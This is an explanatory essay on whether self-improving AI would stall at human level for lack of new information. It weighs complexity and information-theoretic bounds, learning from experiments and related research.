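# Does self-improving AI stop at human level because it has nothing left to learn?

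## The argument, the reply and the terms they use

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines that can design better machines quickly become far more intelligent than humans. The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. Suppose each system designs a successor that works twice as fast, and the first design takes a year. If every design requires the same amount of work, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and any number of generations fit into two years.

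One objection to this picture concerns information. Today's AI systems learn a great deal from people, mostly from text that people wrote, and a pupil who knows everything the teachers know has, on the face of it, nothing left to learn. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. A learner improves only by taking in information that it did not already have.
2. An AI system's information comes from people: their writing, their demonstrations and their judgements of its work.
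3. The stock of information that people hold is finite.
4. A system that rewrites its own code adds nothing to that stock.
5. So once a system has absorbed the stock, its self-improvement stops near human level, meaning the level of skilled people on each task that people have described or demonstrated.

The usual reply is that premise 2 is false. A system that can act (play a move, run a program, mix two chemicals) and observe the results gets information from the world, including some that no person ever had. Anyone who accepts this can grant the other premises and still reject the conclusion.

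Premises 1 and 4 are also less secure than they look. Turing (1950) thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to the mistake of assuming that a mind, on learning a fact, immediately sees everything that follows from it. Since no real mind does this, a system with no new facts might still improve by working out what its old facts imply. How far it could improve this way is a mathematical question.

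The conclusion is milder than it sounds. No single person has all of human knowledge, so a machine that had absorbed it would match specialists in every field at once. A limit on what a machine can learn also doesn't limit how fast it works. Leaving Ashby aside, the engineer J. Storrs Hall states the difference between these two limits most clearly.

 

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, assumed that chips would keep improving at their historical pace. He calculated that ten years after the first AI equalled a person across intellectual work, the same software would run a thousand times as fast on hardware of the same price. It could read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks, though it could learn nothing that a person could not. If the objection is sound, it rules out an explosion in Good's sense but leaves room for a very large change.

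### Learning from examples and learning from trials

Imitation learning means training a system to reproduce examples made by people or other systems. An imitator that learns to write cake recipes from ten thousand cookbooks is rewarded for closely matching what cooks wrote, so a good recipe that no cook has thought of counts as an error. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start out this way, by learning to predict human text.

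Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which attempts that score well become more likely. The recipe program now proposes a cake, someone bakes it, and the program receives a score. After many rounds, it proposes more cakes like the ones that scored well. The environment is whatever responds to the system's actions, which here means the oven, the flour and the person who eats the cake.

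That person can supply the score in two ways, which Silver and Sutton (2025) distinguish in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. An expert can mark a cake recipe before anyone bakes it, in which case the score is an opinion the expert already held. Or someone can eat the cake and report whether it was tasty, which is a measurement that nobody had before the cake was baked. Silver and Sutton call the eater's report a grounded reward. They argue that training on the expert's marks usually puts a ceiling on performance, because the system cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't answer premise 2 by itself, since a system can learn by trial and error for years and pick up only what its judges believe.

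A verifier is a procedure that checks whether an attempt succeeded, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests or a measurement. A puzzle that Turing used to illustrate random search also shows how a verifier works. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Even if nobody knows the answer beforehand, a program can guess at random and check each guess by arithmetic. The number 81 passes, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81.

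An old argument that machines can outdo their makers, associated with Ashby (1956), rests on the same asymmetry. Producing candidate moves or answers is easy, but picking the right one is hard. A program that does the picking amplifies its designer's power of selection, so to the extent that intelligence is selection, the machine can be more intelligent than its designer.

### A limit, a rate and a price

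Some people doubt an intelligence explosion because they think information will limit AI. They may mean that no information is left to learn, that new information arrives slowly, or that each new piece takes more resources to obtain than the one before.

The example of the machine that designs a faster successor in a year shows how much the choice matters. If there is a limit, some generation can learn nothing that would lead to a better design, and the sequence ends no matter how long the machine runs or how much anyone spends.

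Now suppose instead that every new design needs a six-month physical trial, which no amount of thinking can shorten. The trial limits the rate at which new generations arrive but doesn't stop them. The gap between generations shrinks towards six months and never falls below it.

For a price, suppose that each design job takes more work than the last. If the work doubles every time, it exactly cancels the doubling in speed, and a new generation arrives once a year. If the work quadruples, the gaps run to one year, two, four, eight. Progress slows badly and still does not end. (A price that became infinite at some level of skill would be a limit under another name.)

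Only the limit makes self-improvement self-limiting. The rate of improvement, or the resources it requires, can still rule out an explosion. Progress in the quadrupling case is not explosive, and an observer who watched it for a decade might well think it had stopped. But someone has to measure how many resources improvement requires and how many are available, because neither follows from the premise that AI systems learn from people.

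### Versions of the objection

No single author seems to own the five-step argument. Its parts come from writers who were often making different points.

The oldest part of the argument is the view that a machine cannot improve itself without bound. Hall found that this view had a fairly strong following among researchers in AI and cognitive science, who called the opposite idea the "bootstrap fallacy". They based their view mainly on experience. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the founding event of AI research, had listed self-improvement among its topics. Over the next half century, researchers tried to build self-improving systems, including the programs AM and Eurisko, but the systems kept stalling at a disappointingly low level.

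Hall set out two further arguments on the same side. The first is that no known intelligence improves itself without limit. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build a chimp-level AI however long they work at it, and adult humans settle into a fairly fixed understanding of the world. The second concerns inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some explanations over others. A strong bias speeds up learning but narrows it, and weakening the bias to make learning more general also makes it hopelessly slow. Any learner quick enough to be useful would then be limited in what it can learn.

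The early programs stalled because they were poor learners, not because they had run out of human knowledge. They were still far below skilled people on almost every task, and libraries of material remained unread. Hall accepted the dictum for many particular machines but rejected it as a law about all possible ones, citing the scientific community as a learner with no visible upper bound. He seems right about the dictum, because the failure of earlier designs is weak evidence about a design that nobody had yet tried.

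The pupil-and-teacher form of the objection is closer to a remark in Steve Newman's essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, written when GPT-4 was a current model. Newman observed that teachers train other teachers, yet education does not spiral upwards, because human intelligence limits the ability to teach. He was describing human teachers, and this was one of several analogies. His separate claim about AI is more careful. He writes that text by human authors is "unlikely to carry us past the level of human ability".

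Schooling has not made pupils endlessly cleverer, but a physics student today learns things that no teacher knew in 1600, because people have run experiments since then. This weakens the analogy. A commenter on the essay who had worked at OpenAI similarly argued that clever people generate their own training data, as mathematicians do when they prove theorems and learn from one another's proofs.

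Most of Newman's case is about how much each improvement returns for the resources put into it. He imagined a manufacturer with production costs of $10 million a year that spends $5 million on a process that cuts those costs by 3%. The firm saves $300,000 a year and takes more than sixteen years to recover its investment. AI research might follow the same pattern. Even supposing that AI systems as good at AI research as the staff of leading laboratories would multiply the research workforce by about a hundred, he expected scarce computing hardware and harder problems to absorb much of the gain. He claimed only that a stall was possible.

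Other sceptics place the ceiling within a factor of about ten of what humankind now knows. They argue that books and the internet already condense what people have learned, so recording everyone's daily life would add little. They add that a simulated world contains only its builders' assumptions, while real experiments are slow and discoveries get harder as a science matures. But experiments that are slow and take increasing effort still produce knowledge, so this last point supports slower progress rather than a ceiling.

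### From the child machine to learning from experience

The reply starts from a proposal by Turing that relied heavily on teachers. He reckoned that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write an adult mind directly, and suggested writing a program like a child's mind and educating it. The plan drew on education, which he noted is one of three things that shape an adult mind. The other two are how the mind was at birth and "other experience, not to be described as education".

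Part of that education would consist of rewards and punishments. Turing saw that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, each reward or punishment gives the pupil at most as much information as the answer to a yes-or-no question. Twenty answers can single out one possibility among about a million, which is not nearly enough to convey a poem, so he wanted the teacher to give instructions in a language as well.

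Premise 2 fits this machine fairly well. Yet Turing also described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy "the teacher (or some other criterion)", which allows for a criterion that no person applies. Fifteen years before Good, he also raised a similar question. He compared minds to atomic piles, in which an entering neutron sets off a disturbance that dies away if the pile is small and grows if it is large enough. He thought that most human minds respond to an idea with less than one new idea, while a few respond with a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be like those few. He admitted that the comparison was not an argument.

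Silver and Sutton base their case on the experience that the child machine's education left out. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They accept much of the objection. They say that imitating people "likely cannot" produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects, and that AI developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong system. Elsewhere in the essay they say without qualification that agents trained by human-centred methods cannot go beyond existing human knowledge.

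From there they reach the opposite conclusion about where AI is heading. A system that learns from its own interaction with an environment gets better data as it improves, because a stronger system attempts harder things. To show what happens without such data, they imagine an AI trained only on the thinking of some past age. Five thousand years ago it would have explained a physical problem by spirits, a thousand years ago by God, and three hundred years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles, which a machine confined to the texts of the time could not have done.

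Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. It later reached medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

AlphaProof is strong evidence that a system can surpass its human examples when it has a reliable verifier. It is weaker evidence about learning from the world, because whatever a proof checker accepts already follows from the axioms. It is at least as relevant to Turing's point about consequences that haven't been worked out as it is to premise 2.

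The essay is a position statement, and its larger claims are predictions. Silver has since acted on them. Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver had left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. Silver restated the view in a WIRED interview in April 2026, according to the essay *The Shape of the Ask*.

The history that Silver and Sutton tell also gives a reason for caution about their argument. Reinforcement learning matched or beat people at Go, chess and poker, but those systems did not progress from simulators with an exact score to open-ended problems where success is hard to define. Silver and Sutton expect to find scores for such problems in real-world measurements such as exam results, energy use, sales or the strength of a material. They sketch how a system might combine these signals to suit a user's goal, but they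 report no experiment showing that the method works. They also concede that some steps, such as drug trials, will still take time, and suggest that these delays may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. This concession is about the rate of improvement and does not imply a limit.

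## Mathematical results on a program that receives nothing from outside

The objection is strongest against a closed system, meaning a learner that receives nothing from outside after it starts. Two theorems limit what such a program can produce, even if it has unlimited memory and can rewrite itself any number of times. Neither theorem is about people, so they bear on human level only if we assume that the program starts with what people have written down.

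### Why a chain of rewrites stays simple

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because one line of code prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list produces it.

Now suppose that program P prints a new program Q. Take the shortest program that produces P and add an instruction to run the result. The combination produces Q, so Q can't be much more complex than P:

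K(Q) ≤ K(P) + c

Here c is the length of the added instruction, which is the same whatever P and Q are.

On its own this would still let complexity creep up by c with every rewrite. A loop removes the creep. To produce the n-th program in the chain, start with P₁, run it to get P₂, run that to get P₃, and stop after n − 1 rounds. The loop has a fixed length, so the only part of the description that grows is the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down:

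K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + smaller terms

Over a billion rewrites, the part that grows comes to a few dozen bits, about enough to spell a short word.

### Why analysis adds no facts about the world

The other theorem concerns knowledge of things outside the program. Shannon information is the reduction in uncertainty that an observation brings, and the mutual information I(X;Y) is how much, on average, learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. If someone computes Z from Y alone, and Z has no other link to X, the data processing inequality holds:

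I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Suppose a witness writes down the first three characters of a car's number plate and misses the last three, which are digits. A thousand plates fit the note, so about ten bits are missing. A detective can study the note for a year, or build a machine to study it, and a thousand plates will still fit. The machine's report depends only on the note, so it can't contain any information about the car that the note lacks. Letting the machine roll dice doesn't help, because the rolls have nothing to do with the car.

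A program that receives nothing from outside derives each successor from the data it started with, so no successor can determine a fact that the data leaves open, such as a car's plate number.

### Mahoney's model and what it leaves out

Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, tried to build a theory of self-improvement around such limits. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), he asked a mailing list for a simulation of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which agents raise their own intelligence. He ruled out programs that change at random and then face a test the agents did not choose, and agents that receive outside information on how to improve. The arguments he listed against self-improvement included the bound on complexity and the idea that an agent able to produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.

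A few months later, Mahoney offered his own formal definition of a recursively self-improving program. According to *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), he treated a goal as a function that assigns a score to every possible output. A program has the goal if its score never falls, and keeps rising, as it gets more time to run. Roughly, one program improves on another if both have the same goal and the first comes to score higher. A recursively self-improving program is the start of an infinite chain in which each program outputs the next, which improves on it. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the n-th program grows no faster than log n, and Yampolskiy concluded that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

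The proof is sound, but it does not by itself establish the conclusion about knowledge. If the goal is to print large prime numbers, a program of a few lines can search for as long as it has time and print the largest prime it has found. Its score rises without limit while its complexity stays the same. So even in Mahoney's model, a tight bound on a program's complexity does not limit how well it can do.

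Another member of the list, Denis (2008), pointed out that "rewriting itself" is hard to define because a computer makes no real distinction between a program and its data. Mahoney agreed and conceded that, under his own definitions, a self-improving program was no different from an ordinary program that does better with more time. He wrote in his answer to Denis that he wanted to capture improvement that makes no use of "external information not available at the start". By that standard, he counted books on how to write books and the computer-aided design of faster computers as self-improvement, but not machine learning, human education, evolution, the growth of language and culture, or economic development.

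With this stipulation, part of the conclusion is true by definition, because a process that may not take in external information will not gain any. The logarithmic bound is a theorem that doesn't follow from the definition alone, but it applies only to processes that meet the definition, and Mahoney had excluded every process known to have produced more capable minds. Some of the examples he accepted hardly meet the definition. He included genetically engineering people to have larger brains, but anyone who tried that would have to observe how the brains turned out, which would bring in external information. Stuart Armstrong had already objected, in an exchange with Mahoney that June, that it was unclear what "figuring out for themselves" meant.

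The model therefore supports premise 4, that a system rewriting its own code adds no information. It has no bearing on premise 2, that AI systems get their information only from people.

The idea that an agent able to produce a better agent must already be as good also has a formal version, which Yampolskiy sketches as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program that cannot solve some problem rewrites itself into one that can. The rewriting could count as part of its solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. This argument works only if it ignores time. A program that cannot solve a problem in an hour may take a week to rewrite itself and then be able to solve problems of that kind in an hour. Most people would call that an improvement, and it involves no contradiction.

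### Complexity and capability

A Twitter user called atroyn used the complexity bound to argue that recursive self-improvement is impossible. Atroyn defines intelligence as the ability to predict the world correctly from the information available. On this view, a more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it must be more complex itself. To improve itself, a program would have to print a program more complex than itself, which the bound rules out. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes the argument and answers it.

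Better predictors need not be more complex. An ideal reasoner that starts from a simple rule for weighing hypotheses and updates it correctly has a short description. A bad reasoner makes its own particular mistakes in thousands of situations, and a full description has to list them. One commenter on the post compared two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other, which is shorter and more accurate, stores the ball's starting position, its velocity and the strength of lunar gravity, and computes a parabola.

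A commenter in an earlier LessWrong thread, *does kolmogorov complexity imply a bound on self improving*, noted that almost all modern computers contain a hardware source of randomness. A program with access to one can keep raising its own complexity by storing the output, without getting better at anything.

Atroyn's argument is easier to defend if he meant the shortest program that reaches a given level of accuracy, as he may have. If p₁ is that program, no better program can be shorter than p₁, and any program p₁ prints can be at most slightly more complex than p₁. But the first self-improving AI written by people is very unlikely to be the shortest program for its level of skill. Even the shortest program might make its predictions by building a better predictor and running it, which would look just like self-improvement from the outside.

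Another commenter on the post cited a theorem that does connect complexity with skill. A program that can eventually learn to predict every computable sequence up to some high level of complexity must itself be highly complex. So a simple closed program will never master some tasks. But a useful system only has to predict the sequences it encounters, rather than every sequence the theorem covers, and many of those it encounters, such as the path of the ball, follow short rules.

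The complexity bound also excludes little because it can't rule out a program producing something that the program already has a test to recognise. For example, if a program contains a test for correct proofs of some theorem, then "the first text, in order of length, that passes the test" completely describes one such proof, and the description is hardly longer than the test itself. The same is true of a circuit design or a piece of software. A commenter in the earlier thread applied this to intelligence, proposing to choose a measure of intelligence, run every possible program against it for some fixed number of steps, and keep the winner. That procedure also has a short description. Others replied that one formal measure of intelligence is uncomputable and that no agent does well without some knowledge of its environment. The search would also take hopelessly long. These are serious obstacles,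 but they concern time and the choice of test, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure.

### What rewriting can never compute

A different limit remains even with unlimited time. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) considers a system with access to a fixed resource A, such as a database or a teacher. Lu shows that if each revision is itself computed with A, every finished problem-solver in the chain can decide only yes-or-no questions that some program with access to A could decide, however long it took. This holds even when the system rewrites the part that does the improving.

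This permanently rules out some feats. For example, no ordinary program can ever rewrite itself into one that decides, for every program, whether that program stops. But C(A) is equally large for the simplest general-purpose computer and the most sophisticated AI, provided that both have enough memory, so this limit has nothing to do with human level. Lu says that the theory doesn't limit the extent or rate of practical improvement.

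The same paper covers when a pupil can safely dismiss its teacher, and a small example bears on premise 3, the claim that people hold a finite stock of information. The teacher has a secret rule about whole numbers. The rule depends on some of the last three binary digits of a number, and gives 1 if an odd number of those digits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The pupil knows the form of the rule but not which digits it uses. It asks about the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and is told 0, 1 and 1. Two rules fit these replies. One uses the ones and twos digits, and the other uses only the fours digit. They give different answers for the number 1. If the pupil had asked about 1 instead of 6, it would have known the rule and could have answered correctly for every whole number without consulting the teacher again.

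A finite amount of information from a teacher can settle infinitely many questions, as long as the pupil knows what kind of rule to look for and the teacher never makes a mistake. Lu proves that no general method can work out, from arbitrary code, which set of questions would be enough. In one of the paper's experiments, pupils stopped asking once their predictions had stabilized, and in 193 of 600 trials they stopped too early.

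### The factors of a large number

Both theorems assume that a learner already knows everything that follows from what it has, an assumption Turing warned against. This leaves out the computation needed to work out those consequences. For example, a number determines its prime factors, but finding them can take an impractical amount of computation with known methods if the number is large.

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, which the number alone determines. Someone who tries dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, finds them on the twenty-third attempt, as 83 × 97. In Shannon's sense, this discovery provides zero bits of information to someone who already knows the number, because only one answer is possible. The Kolmogorov complexity of the pair also exceeds that of 8,051 by at most a constant, since "the prime factors of 8,051" describes the pair completely.

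Factoring a number of more than 600 digits, the kind used to protect much of the world's encrypted traffic, also gains zero bits of information and adds no complexity. Yet nobody knows how to do it on an ordinary computer in any reasonable time, and anyone who found the factors could read messages meant for the owner of the key.

The person who found them would still have to intercept the messages, because arithmetic can't reveal what a stranger wrote this morning. The data processing inequality does rule that out. A closed system can work out anything that follows from what it already has, but not facts that have to come from outside. Some of what an AI would need to improve itself can be worked out this way. For instance, a sealed program can find out whether one sorting method takes fewer steps than another by running both and counting.

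Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, define accessible information as the most that any procedure within a given budget can extract from fixed evidence. If a ball is hidden in one of 1,024 boxes, a complete record of the boxes contains ten bits about where it is. A learner with time to check only half of the record will find the ball half the time, gaining ten bits, and will otherwise rule out half the boxes, gaining one bit. On average it gains 5.5 bits. With more time it gains more, up to ten bits, though the record never changes. Accessible information rises with the budget but never exceeds the limit set by the data processing inequality. Zenil and colleagues conclude that the inequality can't show which of two methods working on the same evidence will discover more.

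### Information for a learner with limited time

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds the time limit into the definition of information. One of its motivating examples is AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose trained network takes up megabytes even though the rules and learning method can be described briefly.

For an observer with time T, the best model of data X is the program that runs within T and minimises its own length plus the expected number of bits still needed to specify X with its help. The length of that program is the epiplexity of X, written S_T(X), which measures the structure the observer can learn. The expected number of bits still needed is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures what looks random to the observer. A page of random digits has almost no epiplexity, because its best model is a single line saying that all digits are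 equally likely.

With these definitions, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. The output's Shannon entropy is still k bits, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is nearly n bits for any fast observer. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

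That theorem concerns apparent randomness, but a learner needs structure, and the evidence about structure is mostly experimental. The researchers used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off at each step according to their own state and that of their two neighbours, under one of 256 possible rules. They started with random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. With rule 30, whose output looks like noise, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving as they trained for longer, and they stored a good deal of structure. The three programs are almost identical and take the same amount of computation to run, but they differ in whether their output contains patterns that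 a limited observer can use.

Finzi and colleagues also examine imitation, using an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the name at the end of a murder mystery, a reader has to work out from the clues who did it. The author doesn't have to do this, because an author can choose the murderer first and write the clues afterwards. So a model that learns to predict human text may need skills that the people who wrote it never used. They tested this with sequences generated from a table of probabilities, part of which they hid from the model. The program that generated the sequences only looked up numbers in the table, but the model learned both to look up the visible numbers and to infer the hidden ones from the sequence so far. This is a small, artificial case, but it counts against the assumption that a perfect imitator can have only the abilities of those it imitates.

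The paper's general theorem about structure proves only that the epiplexity of some data sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size, which is a very low minimum. Finzi and colleagues conjecture that no fixed bound limits how far the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length. They also stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a learner absorbs, not whether that structure is useful for any particular task.

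Self-improvement faces a further difficulty. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), an application to markets, notes that a simulator can teach a learner a great deal only because the learner doesn't have the simulator's code. Once the learner has the code, there can be far less structure left to learn. A program that studies its own output already has the code, but whether this matters again depends on time. In one of the cellular automaton experiments, models with little computing power learned many rules of thumb about how patterns move and collide. Above a certain level of computing power, a model that could work through the intermediate steps did better, probably because it had found the short exact rule, and the measured structure fell abruptly. A learner needs nothing beyond the code if it has enough computing power to run it, but otherwise it still has something to learn from the results.

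### Training a successor on one's own output

Time and a source of learnable structure are still not enough for improvement. Zenil and colleagues consider what happens when a model's only task is to produce a successor that imitates it. Let Q be the probabilities that the model assigns to different texts, and R those of its successor. Standard training minimises the successor's average surprise at texts drawn from Q, which is

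H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of the old model's output, and the successor can't change it. D(Q‖R) measures how much R differs from Q. It is never negative and equals zero only when R = Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the old model.

In practice, each generation copies the previous one imperfectly because it learns from a finite sample. If every generation learns its probabilities from N samples of the previous one, a standard measure of diversity shrinks on average by a fraction 1/N each time. With N = 100, about 37% of the original diversity remains after 100 generations. This is a simple version of model collapse.

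A little outside data can prevent the drift. Suppose each generation mixes some real data into its training. The original error disappears in the long run if the shares of real data add up to infinity, even if each share is smaller than the last. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, one hundredth of the error is left after 99 generations, but with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. Zenil and colleagues present this as a correction of the stronger claim that the share of real data must stay above some fixed minimum. The mixing model leaves out sampling noise, and the samples must also grow fast enough to suppress that noise.

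The theorems rest on narrow assumptions and support a more modest claim than the paper's title, which says that self-improvement and the singularity "Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis". Imitating itself doesn't move a system in any particular direction, so to improve, the system needs some criterion other than resemblance to its predecessor. In the paper, "symbolic model synthesis" means building and testing explicit hypotheses, and a neural network that does this qualifies. The theorems don't indicate how near such systems are.

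Zenil and colleagues do not regard a chess program that plays against itself as closed in the sense that matters to them, because the rules of chess determine who won, regardless of the program's own evaluation. They treat proof checkers and measurements of running time the same way. A sealed computer can contain all of these, so it could still distinguish better results from worse ones while receiving nothing after the start.

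Their harder question is what happens when the criterion itself has to improve. The rules of chess are fixed, but an intelligence explosion would have to reach areas for which nobody supplied a test in advance. As a system takes over more of its own evaluation, it becomes harder to tell whether it is getting better or only becoming more consistent with its own judgments. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a related hypothesis, that lasting self-improvement requires a sufficiently complete description of the thing to be improved, and that below some threshold of completeness the process levels off or degrades. No measure yet exists that would show where the threshold lies.

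### Choosing improvements on limited evidence

A program with a sound criterion can still reach wrong conclusions if it has only limited data to apply the criterion to. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study a learner that may change its own design whenever the change raises its score on the data it has. They want to preserve a standard guarantee from learning theory, that a learner with enough examples will, with high probability, come close to the best predictor available to it, whatever process generates the data.

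Suppose a learner has to sort points on a line into plus and minus, and draws the boundaries with a polynomial. A polynomial of higher degree can change sign more often. With twenty examples at different points, a polynomial of degree 19 can reproduce any set of labels, even labels chosen by coin flip, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will label a twenty-first point correctly. A learner that raises the degree each time the fit improves will reach degree 19 even though each step looked like progress.

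Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the predictors the learner could reach under its own rule for accepting changes. Capacity is roughly the number of points the predictors could label in every possible way. They also give a rule that keeps a learner within the limit, which is to accept a change only if performance on separate validation data improves by a set margin and the new capacity stays below a cap that depends on the number of training examples.

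The theorem assumes independent examples from a fixed source and concerns worst-case guarantees, so a learner that breaks the rule may still do well if the world happens to suit it. The theorem also covers only the number of examples, not computing time. Under these assumptions, a closed system's limits depend on whether it can produce new labelled examples. A system learning to identify prime numbers can calculate as many as it needs, and the cap can rise with them, but a system learning to predict which patients will respond to a drug has only the records it started with.

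## Mathematical results on an agent that can act

Suppose the system that predicts which patients will respond to a drug can also treat a new patient and see what happens. In the mathematics, this adds a single term. If a learner has data Y about some fact X, takes an action and observes a result O, its total information about X is

I(X; Y, O) = I(X; Y) + I(X; O | Y)

The first term on the right is the information in the old data, and the data processing inequality still limits how much of it analysis can extract. The second term is the information the new result adds, which is always zero for a closed system.

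A learner can estimate the second term before it acts. The expected information gain of an action a is the learner's present uncertainty minus the uncertainty it expects to have afterwards, averaged over the results it might see:

gain(a) = H(X) − Σₒ P(o | a) H(X | o, a)

The detective with half a number plate has a thousand candidates for the last three digits. Asking a passer-by whether they were 417 gains about a hundredth of a bit of information on average, because the answer is almost certain to be no. Asking whether the first of the three was below five gains one bit, the most a yes-or-no question can gain on average. Walking round the corner and reading the plate gains about ten bits.

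### Choosing the test

Suppose a type of rope breaks at some load between 0 and 1,024 kilograms, and an engineer with a supply of identical ropes wants to find that load to within a kilogram. She hangs 512 kilograms on the first rope. If it holds, she hangs 768 on the next one. If it breaks, she hangs 256. Each test halves the range, so she needs ten tests (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

A colleague has only old records of ropes that held or broke under loads spread at random over the same range. The breaking load lies between the heaviest load that held and the lightest that broke. After n records, this gap averages 2/(n + 2) of the range, so he needs about two thousand records to get it down to a kilogram. Once he has read a thousand, only about one new record in five hundred falls inside the gap and narrows it. The difference between the engineer and her colleague grows with the precision required. To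 find the breaking load to within a millionth of the range, she needs twenty tests and he needs about two million records.

A teacher who knows the breaking load can teach it with two examples, a rope that held at 700 kilograms and another that broke at 701. This is why learning from people is efficient. But someone has to find the number first, which takes either ten tests or two thousand records.

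Real ropes vary, so a test can give a misleading result and send the search into the wrong half of the range. If one result in ten is wrong, each test gives at most 0.53 bits and the engineer needs at least about nineteen tests, which still leaves her far ahead of her colleague.

In other problems, such as guessing a password, being able to choose tests hardly helps. Suppose a ball is in one of 1,024 boxes and the only test is to open a box. Someone who never opens the same box twice will open about 513 on average, and someone who picks at random each time will open 1,024. No test splits the possibilities evenly, so even the best choice gains only about a hundredth of a bit at first. The engineer's huge advantage therefore depends on which tests her problem allows as well as on her freedom to choose among them.

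### Two explanations for the same records

Some questions remain open no matter how many records are collected. Suppose a survey of ponds finds both weed and snails in 45% of them, neither in 45%, only weed in 5% and only snails in 5%. One explanation is that weed takes hold in half of all ponds by chance, and snails then settle in 90% of the ponds with weed and 10% of those without. The other is that snails reach half of all ponds by chance and bring weed with them, which ends up in 90% of the ponds with snails and 10% of those without. Both explanations predict exactly these figures, so surveying a million more ponds has an expected information gain of zero about which is right.

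A biologist can test whether weed attracts snails or snails bring weed by planting weed in randomly chosen ponds. If weed attracts snails, nine in ten of these ponds should end up with snails. If snails bring weed, only half should have them, because planting weed doesn't affect the snails. If she plants weed in ten ponds and finds snails in nine, the result favours the first explanation by about forty to one.

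A system that reads the biologist's report learns this without planting anything. Human writing contains the results of many experiments, so a system trained on text can learn from experiments as well as surveys, and lacks only the results of experiments that nobody has done.

### A ceiling that depends on the environment

Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is used to study how far learning can go in principle. The predictor starts with every program that could be generating its observations. It gives a program of length L a weight of 2^(−L), so short programs count for more. As observations come in, it discards the programs they contradict and bases its predictions on the rest.

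If the environment is deterministic and the predictor always guesses the next bit that has more weight behind it, it makes at most K mistakes, however long it runs, where K is the length of the shortest program that correctly describes the environment. Each time the predictor guesses wrong, it discards the programs that predicted the wrong bit, which hold at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 2^(−K), because the shortest correct program has that weight and is never discarded. The total can therefore halve at most K times. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a limit of the same order for the usual version of the method, which assigns probabilities to the next bit instead of guessing it.

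Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the corresponding result for environments that involve chance. Let μ be the true probability of the next bit and ξ the predictor's estimate. The expected total of the squared differences between them, over all predictions, is

Σ E[(ξ − μ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ)

up to a constant that depends on the programming language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a limit twice as large because it counts the difference for every symbol that could come next.

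Suppose the shortest description of an environment is 10,000 bits long, a little over a kilobyte. The total then can't exceed about 3,466. Each prediction that is wrong by more than ten percentage points adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such predictions is less than about 350,000, even if the predictor runs forever.

Some outcomes remain unpredictable even when the predictor has nothing left to learn. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives an example in which the digits of π alternate with random digits. The probability the predictor gives to each correct digit of π approaches 100%, but at the random positions the probability it gives to every digit approaches 10%.

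Learning therefore has a ceiling in any environment that a finite program can describe. The ceiling's height depends on K(μ), the complexity of the environment, and not on human teachers. Learning ends when the system predicts its environment as well as anything could, whether that environment is a stream of human writing or a chemistry laboratory. In the laboratory, that may be far beyond what any chemist can do. In a few environments the ceiling is at human level, as in noughts and crosses, which many children can play perfectly.

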